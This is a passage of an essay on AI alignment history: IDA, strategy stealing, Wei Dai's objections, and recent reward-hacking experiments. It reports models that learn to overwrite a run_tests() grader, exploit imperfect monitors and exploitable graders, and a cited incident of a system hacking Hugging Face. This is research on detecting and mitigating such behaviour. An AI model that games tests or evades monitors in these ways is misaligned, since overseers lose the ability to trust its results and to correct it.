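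The pieces are very small. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000² = 10⁸ two-word phrases, so his guess is that inputs of about two words are probably safe and inputs of about seven words probably aren't. In principle, someone could record the person's response to every possible input and replace the person with a lookup table.

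The limit is so severe because some input, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn an overseer against the system. The corrupted copy could then pass the attack on to others. Larger teams are more likely to include a corrupted copy. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of meeting such an input, a tree of 364 copies has a 97% chance of containing at least one that is corrupted (1 − 0.99³⁶⁴). If the set of inputs is small enough, developers could hope to verify that none of them would corrupt an overseer.

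As a result, the overseer loses whatever people know only when they see a whole task. Someone who sees a few words at a time can't translate a sentence as well as someone who reads all of it. Christiano thought that much of this could be recovered, and tested the idea with a game about images. One player says that a picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends the claim about the ears with a claim about two lines meeting at an angle, and so on down to a single pixel that a judge may inspect. He believed that the honest player could win quite easily. Saunders observed that humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn that instead of learning to reason from humans. Saunders ended the post more nervous about IDA than before.

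Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, and Dai recalled that Christiano himself was about 50/50 between the two designs. The defence also leaves part of Dai's problem unsolved, because Dai had already assumed a low-bandwidth overseer and was worried about bugs in the rules for splitting up tasks, which work much like a program. Christiano had acknowledged that this approach removes only the weaknesses that come from the human.

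### Experiments with flawed graders

By 2019, researchers had used RL with learned rewards in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated movement, and had avoided reward hacking in at least some cases. Dai suspected that this was only because the training used limited computing power, and that the result wouldn't hold at larger scales.

That suspicion has held up well. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), reward hacking has grown substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale. The paper counts a recent incident, in which an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as egregious misalignment.

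Small experiments show the mechanism more clearly. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, but a solution could include its own run_tests() and overwrite the real one. The prompt named the function but didn't hint that it could be overwritten. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. In every run without a safeguard, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it cheated on about 79% of test problems, even though the researchers had varied the function's name. On another 14%, it gave a correct answer but also tried to overwrite the function. A model trained without the loophole cheated on roughly 0% of problems.

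At the starting rate of 0.09%, batches of 256 answers produced about one attempt every four steps, which was enough for training to reinforce. The researchers had turned off the model's "thinking" mode, so the behavior didn't depend on long private planning. This fits Dai's account of selection, although code that replaces its own test is much easier to spot than an innocent train of thought that happens to fool the grader.

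The same researchers tried adding monitors, which resemble Hubinger's separate check. When a perfect monitor penalised cheating, the rate stayed near zero. When it only removed cheating answers from training, the rate rose to 0.9%, apparently because correct answers that also tried to overwrite the test stayed in. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the rate averaged 15%. Accuracy wasn't the only factor, since a probe that read the model's internal activations was right only 80% of the time but, with penalties, brought cheating to zero. In some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor, as one would expect if training can exploit a monitor like any other evaluator.

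EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* had much more trouble producing the behaviour. EleutherAI, an open research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and put clues to the exploits in the problem descriptions. It mainly trained the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, which learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's score and a secure grader's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

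The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't readily carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. This could explain why a smaller Qwen model cheated so easily in the other experiment, where every problem had the same loophole. A flaw in an overseer's judgement may therefore be most dangerous when it is easy to find by chance and common across tasks.

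Selection can do harm even without any training. *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* describes generating several solutions to a mathematics problem and keeping the one that a language model judges best. Choosing from too many solutions can reduce the proportion of correct reasoning. Such selection doesn't capture the dynamics of real training, according to the post, but it does isolate the step on which Dai's argument depends.

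A trained model may merely repeat what earned rewards, or it may actively seek them. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* calls the first "reward-instilled reflexes" and the second "flexible reward-pursuit", and classes a set of recently catalogued misbehaviours as reflexes. Dai's problem can arise from reflexes alone. Reflexes may also be easier to remove, and Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes removing them by distillation. Developers would first train a capable model with RL, including in settings where it learns to cheat, and then train a new model on the first model's behaviour in settings chosen to show its abilities without its bad habits.

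## Strategy stealing and the objections Dai kept

Even if training produces AI that is trying to help people, someone else may build AI that isn't. Dai's last entry, "strategy stealing ≠ literally stealing strategies", concerns Christiano's reasons for hoping that the helpful AI could keep up. The thread behind it also contains the objection Dai still held after all of Christiano's corrections.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

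Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption* starts from an argument by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. If humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the humans can divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, all 100 players are in the same position, and each can expect 1% of the influence over the future. The humans together can therefore expect to keep 99%.

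The strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible* influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to use it for. They need that freedom because, unlike an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

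Christiano found this most plausible for money and other resources. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Other strategies depend on how many people share a set of values. For example, people might prefer to work with others who share their values. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the other way around.

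Shah wasn't sure how people would reach the starting position. If they had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and weren't fighting each other, he thought they would probably keep their share. But he usually worried about futures in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and he expected the AI to get most of the resources in those futures. The 99-to-1 split fits a world that has mostly solved alignment but where a few people build unaligned AI by accident or on purpose.

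### A term from game theory

Dai at first took the word "stealing" literally. They suggested that the assumption could fail if the unaligned AI used "cryptic strategies", long-term plans that the aligned AI can't observe or understand and therefore can't copy. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would find its strategy by using whatever procedure its rival had used, not by watching the rival, so hiding the plan wouldn't help.

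Dai proposed "strategy matching" as a clearer name, and then learned that "strategy stealing" was already a technical term. In game theory it refers to a short proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses has no strategy that always wins. Suppose there were one. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. If it ever called for a square they already held, they could play anywhere. An extra mark never hurts, so the first player would always win too. The players can't both win, so no such strategy exists. The proof doesn't require the first player to see anyone's plans, or anyone to know what the winning strategy would be.

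Dai pointed out that the two AIs don't have matching goals, as the two players in noughts and crosses do. An unaligned AI plans for some specific long-term goal, not to "acquire influence", so an aligned AI without such a goal can't literally run the same procedure. Christiano agreed, and said the assumption was precisely that good plans for having a long-term impact should translate into good plans for acquiring flexible influence. When Dai asked what the aligned AI would do, Christiano said it would presumably look for a strategy that was good for the user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than an AI looking for a strategy that would serve many different long-term goals.

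Dai also had doubts about the word "assumption", because Christiano seemed to be proposing that people work to make the assumption true. That would make sense only if it weren't too hard and if matching a rival's influence would get people most of what they really want. Otherwise they might do better to coordinate governments to prevent unaligned AI from arising. Christiano replied that he had meant an assumption for use in arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal. Dai then noticed that people, including Dai, sometimes used the phrase to mean only that humans could match a rival's influence, and sometimes to mean also that doing so would lead to an acceptable future.

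### Where the copying breaks down

Christiano thought the assumption was close enough to true to act on, though not strictly true. Most of his post describes eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, was that people might not solve alignment. In that case, "build a really smart AI" would be a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, grouped most of the failures by their causes. Some goals are easier to pursue than others, for instance because people can easily check whether an AI or an institution is achieving them. Taylor's argument also requires a zero-sum game, which the real world isn't. In Christiano's example, 1% of the powerful agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% can't copy that strategy.

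People also want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI puts its whole 1% into gaining such influence and humans put in a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the total (1/(1 + 9.9)), nine times its original share. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that the majority might take back, for example by taxing savers. Dai called that "too glib". If people would on reflection wish they had cared more about the long run, they could still lose much of the universe's potential value, even if the loss happened only once.

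Christiano credited Dai with two of the eleven ways strategy stealing could fail. It may be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than of subtler values. Agents with simple, explicit values may also form coalitions more easily. But Christiano noted that a majority can stop a minority's bad behaviour instead of copying it.

Readers who answered a poll in the post were more sceptical than Christiano. Twenty-three of them estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to true to act on. Their median was 28%, and only four gave an estimate above 50%.

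### Deference against a rival that doesn't defer

Correcting the misreading left Dai's main objection untouched. Its steps are:

1. A corrigible AI respects what its user prefers it to do in the near future, including which resources it should pursue.
2. Compared with an ideal strategist, users make mistakes. In particular, they may not realise that some resource is valuable.
3. An unaligned AI has no user to respect, so it can apply superhuman long-term planning to its own goal.
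4. The corrigible AI therefore falls behind, and its rival can take advantage of the user's mistakes as well.

Dai thought resources such as a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes many years to develop could matter as much as money, and that a user might not see the need for them until it was too late.

Christiano replied that the user doesn't need to know which resources are valuable, as long as the user and the AI understand the argument he and Dai were having. If the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful than the ones their own AI is gathering, they would prefer their AI to do what the others are doing, and an AI that serves the user would do that. Christiano added that he might be missing something and probably wouldn't have time to engage much further.

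Dai answered with an analogy to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human player may know that the opponent is getting better positions but not know where to move. All they can do is hand every decision to an AI of their own that aims directly at winning, regardless of how the player would have preferred to win. Likewise, a user who knows from an abstract argument that others are gathering better resources may have no way to catch up, or at least "no corrigible way".

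Handing decisions to an AI is relatively safe in chess because everyone knows what counts as winning. Nobody can specify a good future as exactly, which is why IDA keeps people involved. Christiano thought that estimating a user's values and then optimising for them was much worse than optimising for "what the user wants". He preferred a strategy like getting into a good position to influence the world and asking the user later. But the AI would still have to know which positions are good when the user doesn't.

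Dai also restated the objection in a separate comment so that Christiano would have something concise to answer when he returned to the subject. Dai thought it was unjustified to treat success as the default until someone explained what a human and an AI actually do when they "steal" a strategy, and how this is both corrigible and competitive. Christiano replied that he was mostly giving up on communicating about it for now "because it seems too hard". The thread continued, but turned to what he meant by short-term preferences.

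His answer to that question helps with the chess example. If the AI serves the preferences the player would have on reflection, it should choose the winning move even if the player doesn't understand it, because the player would choose it too after enough study. The difficulty returns if the player can overrule the AI. Suppose the AI gives up its queen for an advantage fifteen moves later, and the player sees only the lost queen and takes the move back. A corrigible AI accepts this, but nobody takes back the opponent's moves. The size of this disadvantage depends on how often people overrule good decisions they don't understand and how much they lose each time. Dai and Christiano never estimated it. The disadvantage might be small if AI could explain its decisions well, though by Dai's argument about persuasion, people would also need to tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one.

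### Why IDA is supposed to be safe

If corrigibility has a cost, it would help to know how much of IDA's safety depends on it. A commenter under *List of resolved confusions about IDA* had "gone back and forth a few times" about why anyone should expect IDA to avoid catastrophe, and gave several possible reasons:

- Training starts with human imitation or approval, which is safe, and amplification doesn't make it unsafe.
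- Corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so an AI that is nearly corrigible will become more so.
- Researchers will invent techniques for improving worst-case performance, so that a model avoids disaster even on unusual inputs.
- There is some other reason.

Yudkowsky seemed to think that Christiano was relying on safe imitation. The commenter understood Christiano to have replied that he was relying on the worst-case techniques instead, but wasn't certain of this, and the question stayed open.

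The reasons may be parts of one argument. Safe imitation would provide the starting point for Christiano's induction, worst-case techniques would protect the distillation step, and the basin of attraction would allow for small errors along the way. If so, IDA needs all of them, and each has a weakness. Imitation is less reassuring once distillation relies on RL. The basin of attraction has the drawback that Dai described. The commenter described the worst-case techniques as something "we're going to invent".

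### Technology faster than philosophy

Strategy stealing lets people gain influence first and decide how to use it later. Dai questioned whether they can always wait. Some highly consequential decisions, such as how to bargain with distant civilisations, might have to be made early, as measured by how much computing an agent has done rather than by the calendar. The computing needed to race for resources could use up that early period. Finnveden replied that most computing should be harmless in this respect, since an AI that works out better cooling for computer hardware learns almost nothing about such bargaining.

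Dai's wider worry is that AI may speed up technology more than philosophy. Engineers can test whether a new chip is faster, but nobody has a comparable test for an argument about values. People could gain enormous power, and very persuasive AI, before they can tell whether their reasoning about what to do is good. Dai calls the missing subject metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai wrote that settling questions about values seems to need a metaphilosophical breakthrough so convincing that everyone agrees on the right way to reflect. Dai also suspects that morality is largely a status game. Few people want to admit that they hold a moral view to gain status, so the subject gets little attention.

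By the end of 2025, Dai was arguing that this work needs far more time than AI developers are likely to allow. In *Wei Dai's Shortform* on LessWrong, Dai wrote that early AI safety researchers made "a clear mistake" by giving too little weight to the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. Defending people against AI-powered manipulation may depend on metaphilosophy, which Dai thinks could take several decades at least. Other risks that don't involve an AI takeover may take just as long to address. For instance, protecting the welfare of AI systems may require a good understanding of consciousness.

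Dai also blamed some attitudes that the field inherited from Yudkowsky, including the belief that alignment researchers could solve the necessary philosophical problems themselves while building a safe AI. Dai compared AI companies to a firm building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists, and knew of only one professional philosopher, Amanda Askell, working at a company trying to build aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence). Dai admitted that they had perhaps argued too weakly against some of these attitudes, having benefited from a community that took Dai's philosophical ideas seriously.

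One person thought that no pause long enough to help was politically achievable, and another doubted that even decades would be enough for problems people have worked on for centuries. Both objections apply to Dai's remedy and don't make the danger any smaller. In a third reply, someone disputed the diagnosis, arguing that theoretical computer science, and AI theory in particular, finally makes such problems tractable by reframing them. Someone else answered that the reframing would remove everything that makes people care about the problems. If the third reply is right, philosophy could speed up along with the rest of AI research, and Dai's case for a long pause would be much weaker.

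Dai's 2025 post on legible and illegible safety problems applies the same concern to the choice of research. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI until someone solves it. If a problem is illegible, they may deploy the AI anyway because they don't see the problem. Solving legible problems can do harm by bringing deployment forward while illegible ones remain. By this reasoning, even a success for IDA could be dangerous if it convinced a company that its well-meaning AI was ready to deploy. In a later exchange, Dai encouraged philosophers to make neglected problems more legible, since trying to solve them directly is very hard and probably not the best use of their time.

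### What became of IDA

Around 2018, IDA was one of three prominent proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge alone. The others were debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the next AI. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that alignment researchers discussed IDA far more than the other two. It also agrees with Yudkowsky's criticism that IDA hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies.

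According to the same history, the engineering work of Christiano and his colleagues soon had little to do with any of these proposals. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. The work began with simple behaviours in toy environments and led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions, and later to ChatGPT. This kind of RLHF resembles the first round of IDA, in which a person rates an AI's actions without help, but it leaves out amplification.

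*What just happened?* presents it as telling that the published papers used RLHF to improve performance when the case for IDA had relied on the safety of imitation. Dai's list makes this less surprising, since by 2019 Christiano already expected distillation to use RL.

Christiano later defended the work on RLHF. Without it, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. The history objects that the same reasoning can justify speeding up almost anything. It also reports that Christiano now takes seriously an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves AI without much more hardware. That would leave even less time for the slow philosophical work Dai wants.

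Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Its first technical report was about getting a model to reveal what it knows, a problem close to informed oversight.

Some optimists now make a looser version of IDA's inductive argument. They argue that existing models are already well aligned, and that each generation can help to align and monitor a successor only slightly smarter than itself. They cite "sandwiching" experiments, in which people without expertise use AI help to supervise a model that knows more than they do. These experiments test a single step, on questions where experts can check the answer. Armstrong's doubt about whether good behaviour carries over to the next level of power applies to every later step.
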